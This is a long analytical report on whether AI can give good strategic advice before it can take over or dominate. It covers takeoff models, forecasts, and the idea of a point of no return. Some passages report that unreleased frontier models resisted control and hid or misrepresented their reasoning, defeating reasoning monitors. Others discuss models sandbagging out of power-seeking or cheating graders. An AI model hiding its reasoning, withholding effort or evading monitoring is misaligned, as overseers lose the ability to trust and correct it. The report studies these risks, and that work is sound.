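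Kokotajlo disputed the point about copying in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. He argued that if the leader is progressing 100 times faster than normal, human engineers abroad will still take months or years to work out how its products are made, by which time the products will be obsolete. Davidson replied that those engineers would have AI too. They agreed that much depends on how far that AI is behind the leader's. Davidson estimated that in a very fast takeoff, six months might mean a millionfold difference in effective compute, perhaps like having 1,000 times as many researchers who are also much smarter and think four times faster. But if building up industry took many more years, he expected followers to catch up once software progress ran out. Kokotajlo expected industry to grow too fast for that.

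A single company would have to grow even faster. Forethought imagines one that has sole access to the best AI and acquires $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake the rest in nine months, the company would have to double its capital every month, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Davidson estimated one doubling a year for the period just after human-level AI. At that rate, the company would need almost nine years. He later judged faster doubling more plausible, because the company might already have gone through a software-driven takeoff. Even so, threshold 2 would probably come well after superintelligence by this route.

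### The point of no return

Good advice can become useless before anyone can dominate. In *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo defines the point of no return as the moment when people lose the ability to significantly reduce the risk from AI. In one of his examples, a company has safely contained a superhuman AI, but nobody knows how to make it share human goals, and rivals will soon release their own. The takeover might take years, but people can no longer prevent it. In another, AI companies have become so profitable that political opposition to slowing down is too strong to overcome.

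Kokotajlo's third example requires only persuasive AI, which political factions use so effectively that governments and AI companies can no longer think clearly about the risk. This could happen before AI advisors become useful, in which case the window would be worth little, no matter how late AI reached the three thresholds. The point of no return is even harder to date than the thresholds because it depends on politics as well as AI. He also acknowledges that people might lose influence gradually over several years, with no single day on which it becomes too late.

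### Internal models and released ones

The date when AI capability becomes decisive depends on the strongest AI anywhere, including models that companies haven't released, while most people get advice from released models. In November 2026, the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. In one public example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's AI, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

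These models had not reached threshold 3, because they didn't far surpass people in virtually every field. Threshold 1 may be closer. Mills's sources said that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a misleading account of it. Monitoring a model's written reasoning is one of the countermeasures that delay threshold 1, so the threshold comes earlier if monitoring stops working.

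Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases, while Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Holding models back could protect the public from misuse, but it gives everyone outside the company less time to use AI advice before capability becomes decisive. Suppose a company has a model good enough for strategic advice in January 2027, releases it in July, and has an internal model with decisive capability in January 2028. The company gets a year of good advice, and governments that rely on released models get six months. If the company never releases the first model and nobody else builds one as good, those governments get no good advice before January 2028. The company's year of advice may be less useful than it seems, though, because a model that hides its reasoning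 from its developers is a poor source of advice.

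## Whether good advice comes before decisive power

For threshold A, good advice seems to have come before decisive power. AI matched expert forecasters around mid-2026, and by December there was no clear sign that anyone could use AI to take over the world. It is still unclear which will come first for threshold B, which requires AI to multiply society's strategic research, or for threshold C, which requires AI to advise reliably on questions nobody can check quickly.

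The case for expecting that kind of advice before decisive capability rests on four premises:

- AI capability grows fairly continuously, without sudden leaps.
- Useful advice takes less capability than domination.
- People can get models to give the best advice they are capable of giving.
- People can act on the advice in time.

If the first two premises hold, AI will be able to give good advice for some time before it can dominate. Whether anyone benefits depends on the other two. If people can't get the advice out of the models until later, the window for using it opens later, perhaps after AI can already dominate. If they get good advice but ignore it, the window exists but doesn't help them.

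### Whether capability grows without leaps

Many people who worried about AI once argued that the brains of the least and most intelligent humans are so similar that AI should pass from one level to the other extremely quickly, leaving little time for human-level advisors. *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* describes this idea as once widespread, but wrong. The forecasting contests partly support that judgment. AI forecasters trailed Metaculus's professionals for about two years, but closed nearly all of the gap in the last of those years.

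Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a counterexample in *AGI Ruin*. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. But Go has exact rules and every game has a winner, so the program could produce unlimited practice games and grade them perfectly. A program can't practise diplomacy this way. If leaps are most likely in skills that a machine can practise alone, they may bring decisive capability closer without improving advice much.

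Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) argues that technology rarely advances in large jumps, so AI will probably change the world a lot before it can do all the cognitive work that people do. This is a reasonable starting assumption, but most past technologies didn't help design their successors. Forethought expects even self-improving AI to progress more continuously than some stories imply.

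### Three ways to miss the sweet spot

Carlsmith's sweet spot has two conditions. AI must be capable enough to radically improve people's ability to make AI safe, judge its risks and hold back its development, if people can get it to do the work. AI must also have no real chance of disempowering humanity, given people's countermeasures. The second condition covers only threshold 1, so a company with perfectly obedient AI could dominate its rivals (threshold 2) while the world was still in the sweet spot.

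Carlsmith doesn't think it's clear that people will benefit from a sweet spot, and describes three ways they could miss it.

There may be no gap between when AI can help enough and when it can take over, because the same AI could do both. AI might even become able to take over first, which would make the gap negative. Carlsmith's later essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* gives a reason to expect at least a small gap. He expects any AI that could seize control to be as good as top human experts at alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. He notes that a rogue AI would eventually have to solve the same problem for itself. So someone would probably have AI that could do this research for at least some time before losing control of it. The argument is weakest for an AI with narrow skills, because one that took over by breaking into computers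 and designing a pathogen might know little about alignment, and it might not have to solve the problem for itself until after the takeover.

AI may also progress too quickly for good advice to be useful. If the gap between good advice and decisive power equals one year of progress at today's pace, and progress becomes ten times faster, the gap would last about five weeks. A government that needs three months to commission advice, check it and act on it would not benefit in that time.

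The last possibility is that the gap lasts long enough, but people can't get more than mediocre advice from models capable of giving excellent advice.

Carlsmith suggests that different uses of AI may have different sweet spots. Helping rivals negotiate, for example, might take less capability than alignment research. If so, AI advisors could start helping with agreements about AI well before they could help with alignment. He also mentions the worry that people won't be able to tell when they are in the sweet spot.

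### Getting good advice out of capable models

People can usually train AI to do a task well if they can tell good work from bad. When they can't, Carlsmith expects several kinds of failure. A model may appeal to its judges' biases or earn a high score by cheating, or the judges may not know how to evaluate its answer.

Carlsmith divides research by how people judge it. They judge some work by whether it raises a number, such as a model's accuracy at predicting text, and ordinary science by experiments and mathematics. For what he calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy, futurism and some political debate, they rely mostly on thinking and arguing, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement that way. Much strategic advice is conceptual research, though he worries less about forecasting.

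When people can't judge an answer directly, they can try to judge what produced it. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes a suspect's detailed, consistent alibi partly because most people couldn't invent one, but a superintelligence could. Researchers can get better evidence by training a model on easy problems, testing it on harder ones they can still check, and using the results to estimate how it will do on problems they can't check. They could also keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. It's less clear how well such tests apply to advice on a treaty, where even specialists disagree.

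Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are more pessimistic in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), published by the UK AI Security Institute. They argue that AI could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments without any intent to deceive. Errors would go unnoticed because alignment research includes many tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. People could also combine even correct results into an overconfident conclusion.

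The same could happen to strategic advice. Suppose a report's conclusion depends on 20 AI findings, each with an independent 95% chance of being right. The chance that all 20 are right is only 36%. If the findings share an error that the human reviewers would also make, more review by the same people won't reveal it.

A model might also hold back good work on purpose because it wants power. In April 2025, Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming in this way. That judgment is less reassuring about the unreleased models of late 2026. According to Mills's sources, some of them hid their reasoning, which doesn't prove that they wanted power but makes that motive harder to rule out.

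### The view that AI can't help until alignment is solved

MIRI's leaders, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, reject the plan of using AI to make AI safe. As Carlsmith describes their view, AI labour will be unhelpful or unsafe until people have made radical progress on alignment, which today's humans aren't capable of making. A statement of their position from early 2024 recommends making humans smarter first, for example by uploading minds to computers. That would take a long time, so AI development would have to stop in the meantime. If they are right and development doesn't stop, AI will become decisive before anyone can safely use its advice on alignment.

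Carlsmith replies that getting help requires only an AI that safely does alignment research as well as the best humans, and that building one can't be harder than aligning a superintelligence. So if humans could align a superintelligence unaided, they could also build the AI researcher, which would then speed up the remaining work. He denies that this is circular. People can build an AI that does physics without first doing the physics, and they may be able to build one that does conceptual alignment research without first making the conceptual advances.

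His plan begins with experiments, whose results people can judge fairly well. AI would run huge numbers of them, including some on how to judge AI's answers to conceptual questions. People would rely on AI for those questions only after that.

The first part of this reply won't persuade MIRI's leaders, because they don't think unaided humans could align a superintelligence. Carlsmith accepts that both routes may fail. He argues against giving up on AI labour because the alternative, a very long worldwide pause, looks hard to achieve, and because nobody has yet tried seriously enough to automate alignment research well. These are good reasons to try, but they do little to show that the attempt will succeed.

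There is now some direct evidence that AI labour can help. Anthropic set AI agents to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception. On deception, the agents' best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. But the agents had numerical scores to improve, and MIRI's leaders expect the fatal problems to be ones that nobody can safely measure in advance. According to Lawfare's review, Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves three questions unsettled, including what happens before the first superhuman AI.

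Their objection is weaker against ordinary advisors. A government can use AI to estimate whether a ceasefire will hold without trusting it to design a superintelligence. It can compare the estimate with others, track the AI's mistakes and reject its advice when it chooses. If people can get useful advice this way, AI advisors can start helping before anyone solves alignment.

### One scale of capability or several

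Carlsmith's sweet spot treats capability as a single quantity. Commenting on the essay, the alignment researcher John Wentworth called this an obvious oversimplification, though a reasonable one for a toy model. He objected more strongly to the idea of a highest level of capability that someone can deploy safely. He argued that a company that did everything right could safely deploy a more capable AI than a real company could, and that humanity's survival depends on every developer, not just one. Carlsmith replied that he had acknowledged these complications in an earlier essay and had tried more complex versions, but had chosen to keep the model simple.

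Measuring AI capability on a single scale is a simplification that greatly affects the window for useful advice. On that scale, good advice must come before decisive power if it requires less capability. If judgment and technical skill are measured separately, the order also depends on how fast each one grows.

Suppose AI's judgment must double twice, to four times today's level, before it can give good advice, and its technical skill must double five times, to 32 times today's level, before it can dominate.

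*window = 5 × (doubling time of technical skill) − 2 × (doubling time of judgment)*

If AI judgment and capability both double every six months, good advice arrives after 12 months and decisive capability after 30, which gives advisors 18 months to help. If judgment doubles only every 18 months, good advice takes 36 months and arrives six months after decisive capability.

If both skills grew twice as fast, these windows would halve to nine months and minus three, so a faster takeoff doesn't by itself change which comes first. But the order can change if takeoff speeds up only technical skill. If both skills start with a doubling time of six months and technical skill then grows three times as fast, decisive capability arrives after 10 months and good advice still takes 12. The window shrinks from 18 months to minus two. These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters whether judgment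 improves as quickly as technical skill.

### Whether judgment lags behind technical skill

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currencies, thinks good AI advice may not come before decisive power. He argues that AI's abilities are skewed towards short tasks with easily checked answers, even more than human abilities are. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with him, discusses whether AI's philosophical and strategic competence will inevitably lag dangerously behind its skill in coding, mathematics and science.

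The lag comes from how companies train their models. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model tries a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the methods that led to correct answers more likely. Companies can do this millions of times with mathematics problems, but not with a question like whether to sign a treaty, because no program can check the answer.

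This training might even make some kinds of judgment worse by encouraging confident guessing, a serious fault in an advisor. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint* (2026) points out that a typical grader gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly therefore scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by admitting it doesn't know. If the grader deducted one point for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 50%. OpenAI's o3 made up answers to 33% of factual questions about people, about twice the rate of the model before it.

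The training may also narrow the range of ideas a model produces. In some experiments, trained models did better than their untrained versions when each had one try at a problem, but the untrained versions solved more problems when both had many tries. Other researchers dispute this, and the missing ideas may only be suppressed, since asking for several different answers brings some back. The essay's author knew of no evaluation that compared a model's philosophical ability before and after this training. Forecasting would probably be the easiest ability to repair, because developers can correct overconfident probabilities after training. Philosophy would be the hardest, because good philosophers often reject the question as posed.

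The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 shows how much it helps when a result is easy to check. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so nobody had to read it all to know that the result was true. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* reports that they certified the proof the day after its release. An argument of that length for a change in nuclear strategy would be useless, because no computer could check it and no minister could follow it.

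The proof is weaker evidence that AI's judgment is poor. Nobody gave the same model an equally demanding test of strategy, and Levent Alpöge, the mathematician who worked with it, guided its approach for much of the work. Leading AI forecasters had thought such an achievement very unlikely, which is better evidence that AI's abilities are uneven, but this is only one missed forecast.

There are also reasons to expect judgment to catch up. By 2025, Carlsmith found AI better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates and useful for thinking through conceptual questions. Philosophy doesn't have to wait for laboratory results, so AI that was good enough might speed it up more than biology. In the online discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith agreed that companies will want AI that thinks well about concepts, because ordinary science needs that too. In *Can AI do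 philosophy?*, a guest essay for Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog considers it reasonably likely that AI can learn to do good philosophy even though nobody can verify most of the answers.

Mathematical skill may carry over to some of this work. *Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes proofs that start from plausible moral assumptions and reach a controversial conclusion. The mathematics is often easier than what undergraduates do, and the hard part is finding the right assumptions. Such a proof shows that people must either accept the conclusion or give up an assumption. AI could make these choices much clearer, but people would still have to make them.

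A lag in judgment is therefore a much bigger obstacle to reaching threshold C than threshold A. Threshold B lies in between, because strategic research includes a lot of searching, summarising and forecasting that AI already does well. Even if Dai is right about philosophy, Stuhlmüller and Forethought may be right about the tools that existing models could power, because those tools can find the evidence and lay out the arguments while people make the final judgment.

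### Whether decisive power needs judgment too

A lag in judgment makes the window negative only if AI can become decisive without good judgment. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI becomes good at what it can practise, and that most real-world skills can't be practised inside a data centre. He doubts that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. More efficient learning won't help if the data doesn't exist. He thinks simulations won't help either, because some of the data exists only after real customers, voters or opponents react.

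If Reed is right, automating AI research won't quickly produce superintelligence. Companies will first have to use AI throughout the economy and learn from the results, which would postpone threshold 3 and give people time to use AI advice. AI's poor judgment might also delay the automation of research, since choosing experiments takes judgment, and in Epoch AI's October 2026 test two models fell well short of a recent human method.

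But an AI might not need general superintelligence to cross threshold 1 or 2. Hacking is easy to practise because an attack either works or fails. Persuasion also gives quick feedback, since people can say whether they have changed their minds. Dai worries that AI that is strong at persuasion but weak at philosophy could derail human thinking as well as failing to improve it. Governing a conquered world, keeping allies and deciding when to strike depend more on judgment. The window is most likely to be negative if someone can gain decisive power mainly through skills that AI can practise and check on its own.

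### Three possible orders of events

Forethought describes three paths that AI could take, which differ in what changes first.

In a silent intelligence explosion, AI has only modest effects on the world until a breakthrough sets off very rapid progress. Governments and other institutions are much as they are today when extremely capable AI arrives. The window from threshold A is still positive because AI can already forecast well, but few important decision-makers use it. The window from threshold B is close to zero or negative. People might get excellent advice from the superintelligence, but by then they would depend on its goals or on whoever controlled it.

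On the turbocharged economy path, AI agents take on increasingly large tasks and speed up growth and research across many industries, but research still needs people, and an intelligence explosion comes later. The window from threshold A is probably long, and the one from B is probably positive, because businesses pay for much of the analysis and planning that strategic research also needs. Threshold C could still come too late, since few customers pay for better moral philosophy. This path also redistributes power. Forethought expects new billionaires and trillionaires, mass redundancies, and governments that may struggle to keep up with industry. The people who most need good advice could lose much of their influence before they get it.

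On the epistemics first path, AI changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate before it can act independently on a large scale. The window from A is long, the window from B is very likely positive, and there is more time to work towards C. People who use the right systems understand their situation better than anyone can today, and very large-scale agreements may become possible. But the same systems could mislead people. If most people relied on an AI assistant that quietly distorted their beliefs, AI would have changed society's thinking first without ever reaching the opening threshold.

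Forethought favours preparing for the last of these paths, though it is more confident that the order matters than about what the order will be. It thinks the silent path gets too much attention because it is the easiest to picture. The newsletter version, *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, notes that about a billion people were using chatbots every week by late 2025, and that smartphones and navigation apps went from niche to widespread in less than a decade. AI advice might also help many people who never use it directly. Few people read satellite data, but everyone who checks a weather forecast benefits from it, and newspaper readers could benefit from AI forecasts in the same way.

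These facts are evidence against an intelligence explosion that happens completely out of public view, but widespread use of chatbots doesn't mean that people are getting good advice on important decisions. AI could also be visibly changing the economy while the progress that decides who holds power happens in unreleased models inside a few companies.

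## The window if software progress drives a fast takeoff

In a software-driven takeoff, AI keeps improving its own software on the same chips. Better software gives an AI company more and better AI researchers, which speeds up progress, but further progress gets harder as fewer easy discoveries remain.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) compares the two effects using the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research effort behind it doubles. Software has doubled in quality if the improvement is worth as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. If r is above 1, doubling effort more than doubles the AI workforce, so progress keeps speeding up. If r is below 1, progress gradually slows, though it may still be much faster than it was with human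 researchers.

### Davidson and Houlden's model

Davidson and Houlden simulate the loop in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The simulation starts when an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 AI systems that are equally capable and think 30 times as fast, which multiplies its research labour by 900. The company's computing power then stays fixed, so all further progress must come from software. The simulation also assumes that the company never pauses to check whether new systems are safe or legal.

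The central equation is

*dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1 − β)*

where *S* is the quality of the software, *t* is time, *R* is research input and *a* is a constant. λ is below 1 because researchers who work in parallel partly get in each other's way. β reflects how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. Leaving out some scaling constants, research input combines AI labour with computing power for experiments:

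*R = (AI labour)^α × (experiment compute)^(1 − α)*

AI labour grows in proportion to *S*, because better software means more AI researchers. Experiment compute doesn't grow at all. Putting the two equations together gives

*growth rate of software = constant × S^(λα − β)*

Progress accelerates if the exponent λα − β is positive. With the paper's median values (λ = 0.6, α = 0.5, β = 0.25), it is 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05, so each improvement helps the next one slightly more than it hinders it. The ratio of the same two numbers, r, is 0.3 / 0.25 = 1.2.

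The product λα also has a meaning of its own. It is the parallel-labour parameter, *p*, which gives the effect of suddenly adding researchers. With *p* at 0.3, twice as many researchers would speed up progress by only 23%, since 2^0.3 is about 1.23. Together, *p* and r determine how long each doubling of software takes:

*next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))*

If r stayed above 1 forever, software would become infinitely good within a finite time. To prevent this, the model limits how good software can get and lowers r by the same amount at every doubling, so that r reaches zero at the limit. The distance to the limit is measured in orders of magnitude, meaning factors of ten in training efficiency. Effective compute has lately grown about tenfold a year, so each order of magnitude is counted as a year of AI progress at recent rates.

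| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limit, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Parallel-labour parameter (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

### The first few doublings

Forethought estimates that software has recently doubled in quality every three months. An initial eightfold speed-up cuts that to about 11.4 days. With *r* at 1.2 and *p* at 0.3, the formula makes each doubling take 2^(−0.05), or about 0.966, times as long as the one before, so the second doubling takes 11.0 days.

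The rest of the calculation depends on how fast r falls. The paper assumes that software has produced half of recent AI progress and computing power the other half, so a year of overall progress equals two years of software progress, or eight doublings. The median limit of 11 years is therefore 88 doublings away, and r falls by about 0.014 with each doubling.

| Doubling | r at the start | Length in days |
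|---|---|---|
| First | 1.20 | 11.4 |
| Second | 1.19 | 11.0 |
| Third | 1.17 | 10.7 |
| Fourth | 1.16 | 10.3 |
| Fifth | 1.15 | 10.1 |

The first eight doublings, equal to a year of overall progress at the old pace, take 82 days. The next eight take 70 days. After about 15 doublings, r drops below 1 and progress begins to slow. The company makes three years of progress in a little over seven months, and about 4.4 years of progress in the first year.

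Most of that comes from the initial speed-up. If software progress had stayed at eight times its old pace, with no feedback, the first year would have brought four years of progress instead of 4.4. At the median values, the size of the jump the company gets when AI takes over the research therefore matters much more for the first year than whether r is just above or just below 1. The feedback loop matters more at more extreme values of r. With r at 2.4, the second doubling would be 11% shorter than the first, and with r at 0.6 it would be 15% longer.

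### How much progress fits into a year

The authors don't know the right inputs, so they ran the simulation many times with values drawn at random from the ranges above. These are the shares of runs in which a given amount of overall AI progress fitted into a short period:

| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| Three years or more | 57% | 41% |
| Ten years or more | 18% | 12% |

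They recommend taking only the first digit seriously, so the chances for a single year are about 60% and 20%. AI went from GPT-2 to ChatGPT in three years, and from ChatGPT to o3, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, in another three. Either step would be a lot of progress for one year, especially starting from AI that already matches the experts at AI research.

Making ten years of progress in one year requires that the limit on software be distant and that returns stay high until software gets near it. Making thirty years of progress in one year would take an efficiency gain of 30 orders of magnitude, or some new kind of AI for which effective compute is no longer a good guide. This position therefore falls between that of people who doubt that the loop can accelerate at all and that of people such as Bostrom, who has found it plausible that AI could go from human level to superintelligence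 within days or weeks.

Two variants of the model give broadly similar answers. The first allows for the time it takes to train each new generation of AI. As progress speeds up, training has to get shorter, so the company uses some of its software gains to train faster instead of increasing capability. This hardly changes the results. The second lets AI speed up research gradually over the years before it takes over the research completely. The chance of three years of progress in one barely moves, at 59%, but the chance of ten years in one rises to 32%. The paper attributes this rise to the more optimistic values for r and for the limit in this variant, chosen because it starts earlier, when more easy improvements remain.

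### How much of this is guesswork

Every input involves a good deal of judgment. For the initial speed-up, five AI researchers estimated how much faster overall progress would go with the imagined AI workforce. Their answers averaged 5 when they judged the total directly and 14 when they judged each source of speed separately. These averages correspond to 10 and 28 for software progress alone. The model's equations suggest about 15. The model uses a median of 8, below all three software estimates, because weaker AI will probably have made the easiest improvements already.

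The estimate of r starts from one good measurement and adjusts it several times. The research group Epoch AI found that each time the number of computer vision researchers doubled, training efficiency doubled 1.4 times. Forethought doubles this to 2.8 because more efficient training also makes AI more capable, then raises it to about 4 to include improvements made after training, such as better prompting. It lowers the estimate to 3 because computing power for experiments is fixed, and to 1.7 because researchers will have no new scale of hardware on which to find new tricks. Finally, Forethought subtracts 0.5 because discoveries will have become harder by 2030, and arrives at 1.2.

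Changing one step can be enough to remove the acceleration. For the first adjustment, small machine-learning experiments suggested multiplying by 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. The authors chose 2. With everything else unchanged, r would have been about 1.0 using 1.7 and about 1.5 using 2.5. Their separate estimate, which counts only lower running costs and ignores gains in capability, gave an r between 1 and 2, so they still think acceleration is fairly likely.

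They admit that the limit on software progress is their weakest input. They assume that the first AI able to automate research will need about 10,000 times as much computation to train as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. They then list ways in which AI could learn more efficiently than a brain, such as better data or direct communication between copies, and guess a range for each. Multiplying these guesses gives an efficiency up to 14 orders of magnitude beyond the brain's, which they cut to 10 because 14 seemed extreme. Nobody has recorded gains close to this size. The largest that Epoch AI reports is about two orders of magnitude, over three years.

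The paper describes its estimate as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and applies the phrase "garbage in, garbage out" to it. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software-driven takeoff would last beyond one order of magnitude, or about a year's worth of progress. The smooth curves could also be wrong in either direction, since superhuman AI might find a radically better way to build AI, or current methods might stop working soon after research is automated. The assumption of a fixed chip supply is deliberately pessimistic, because a company would in reality keep buying chips.

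### From coding to research taste to self-improvement

The AI Futures Project objects more to what the model measures than to the guesses. It expects a software-driven takeoff to depend mainly on research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them. Its own AI Futures Model tracks research taste directly and allows the company's supply of chips to grow.

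In that model, AI first learns to do all the coding. The company can then set up experiments much faster, but its supply of chips still limits how many it can run. Better coding therefore adds less and less, and further gains come mainly from running better experiments. The time between an automated coder and an AI with the research taste of the best human researcher depends on how good AI's taste is when coding is automated, how quickly it improves, and how much the faster coding helps.

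After that, AI's research taste improves while good ideas become harder to find. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even without more chips or better coding. If it doesn't, the takeoff stalls and the company needs more computing power to reach superintelligence. Both outcomes occur in the simulations, and the fastest runs go from a superhuman researcher to superintelligence in months.

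A takeoff driven by software progress can't go far unless AI has research taste as well as coding skill. Research taste is a kind of judgment, so this gives some reason to hope that the AI would also give good advice. But AI could learn to judge experiments long before it can judge treaties, because experiments give quick feedback.

In December 2025, Eli Lifland, who works on the model, estimated how long it would take to get from an automated coder to superintelligence. With his inputs, the model gave a 26% chance of less than a year and a 43% chance of less than three. He raised these to 30% and 60%, which imply a median of roughly two years. The model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy, which he thought could make a real difference within a year or more. Companies with huge amounts of AI labour could also switch to research that needs fewer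 experiments.

Only some of the model's inputs come from data, and the group calls the rest intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo considered it the best model of its kind but trusted it less on the speed of takeoff than on its start date. Swapping one model for the other therefore still leaves guesswork, but in different places.

### How the forecasts have moved

The group's first detailed forecast was *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Forethought roughly calculated that its own model gave about a 20% chance of a faster takeoff. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and they later raised this figure to about 75%. At 65%, the one-year takeoff would take about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029. They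 expected it to take even longer unless AI sped up the research, because computing power and staff would grow more slowly.

The AI Futures Project's dates for automation changed much more than its view of takeoff. Its December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*. By April 2026, its forecasts were getting earlier again. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because AI had improved faster than expected at long coding tasks.

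In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. But they lowered their probability of a very fast takeoff after adding a delay they had overlooked, the time needed to train a new AI model before anyone can benefit from a better algorithm. Halstead suspected that the forecasting model was missing other such delays, so in a quarter of his simulations he set a minimum of six months between an automated coder and AI that matches the top experts in virtually every field.

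On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts sharply earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responding to METR's finding that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. All of them now thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster in the group, had previously given a 50% chance of one before 2029. The group also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. It defines superintelligence as a further step, in which AI is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as the best humans are ahead of the median professional.

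The 2027 date comes from several estimates. Extending the recent trend in research taste linearly gave July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does gave late 2027. Staff estimates of how much faster AI makes them gave mid-2028. A simple model by Davidson gave superintelligence in about a year if the software loop accelerates.

The group also kept only those runs of the AI Futures Model that matched METR's finding, and got a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. That figure deserves the least weight, because even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one the group inferred. The estimate therefore discards nearly all of the model's runs and relies on the few that remain. The more natural conclusion from such an unlikely result is that something in the model is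 wrong. The group agrees, and lists possible errors without settling on one.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's findings on the automation of AI research can't show that a superhuman AI researcher would soon lead to AI that outperforms experts in everything else. Like Reed, Tadepalli thinks progress in other fields may depend on data from outside AI companies. Anyone who expected a ceiling on that progress before METR's report still has the same reasons to expect one. This objection matters more for the end of the window than for its middle. Tadepalli also doubts how much of Anthropic's speed-up came from AI.

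Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, changed his views less than the AI Futures Project did. He called METR's findings a strong reason to expect automation sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect progress to keep accelerating afterwards, and wrote that it "could still go either way". Much of the November reaction conflated these two claims.

Other forecasts from that month vary widely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). In a debate he then recorded (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do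 next*), Erdil gave about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040.

METR's simpler model, which projects 99% automation of AI research in about 2032, falls somewhere in the middle, but it came out before METR measured the speed-up at Anthropic.

In October 2025, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, told Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that people might have 12 months, two years or six years to use early transformative AI against the dangers of its successors. The podcast's summary describes the time from automated AI research to uncontrollable superintelligence as perhaps a year or less. Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads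 to superintelligence within a year. Her shortest figure is close to Stuhlmüller's 6 to 12 months, but her range extends to six years.

### What this means for the three thresholds

None of these forecasters calculates the length of the window for thresholds A, B and C, so the estimates below are this report's own calculations from their numbers. They use closing threshold 3, superintelligence, and assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

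The calculation requires a date for superintelligence, but Davidson and Houlden measure years of progress instead. They do cite a rough estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt of the effect of a millionfold increase in effective compute, or six years of progress. He estimates that AIs that started out as good at AI research as top human experts would end up ahead of the top expert by about three times the gap between that expert and a median one. That lead is well above the one in the AI Futures Project's definition of superintelligence, at least for AI research.

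With the median inputs, the simulation takes about 26 months to produce six years of progress, because returns fall a long way by the end. This assumes no new chips. If computing power kept growing at its recent rate and added half a year of progress every year, the time would fall to about 17 months. It may be shorter still, because extra chips would also allow more experiments.

The table combines this with the forecasts above in three scenarios:

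- Very fast: AI automates research in mid-2027, and superintelligence follows six months later. This is close to what Kokotajlo expects.
- Fast: automation comes at the end of 2027, and superintelligence 17 months later.
- Late but fast: automation comes at the start of 2032, as in METR's simpler model, and superintelligence a year later.

| Opening threshold | Very fast | Fast | Late but fast |
|---|---|---|---|
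| A, reached in mid-2026 | 18 months | 35 months | 78 months |
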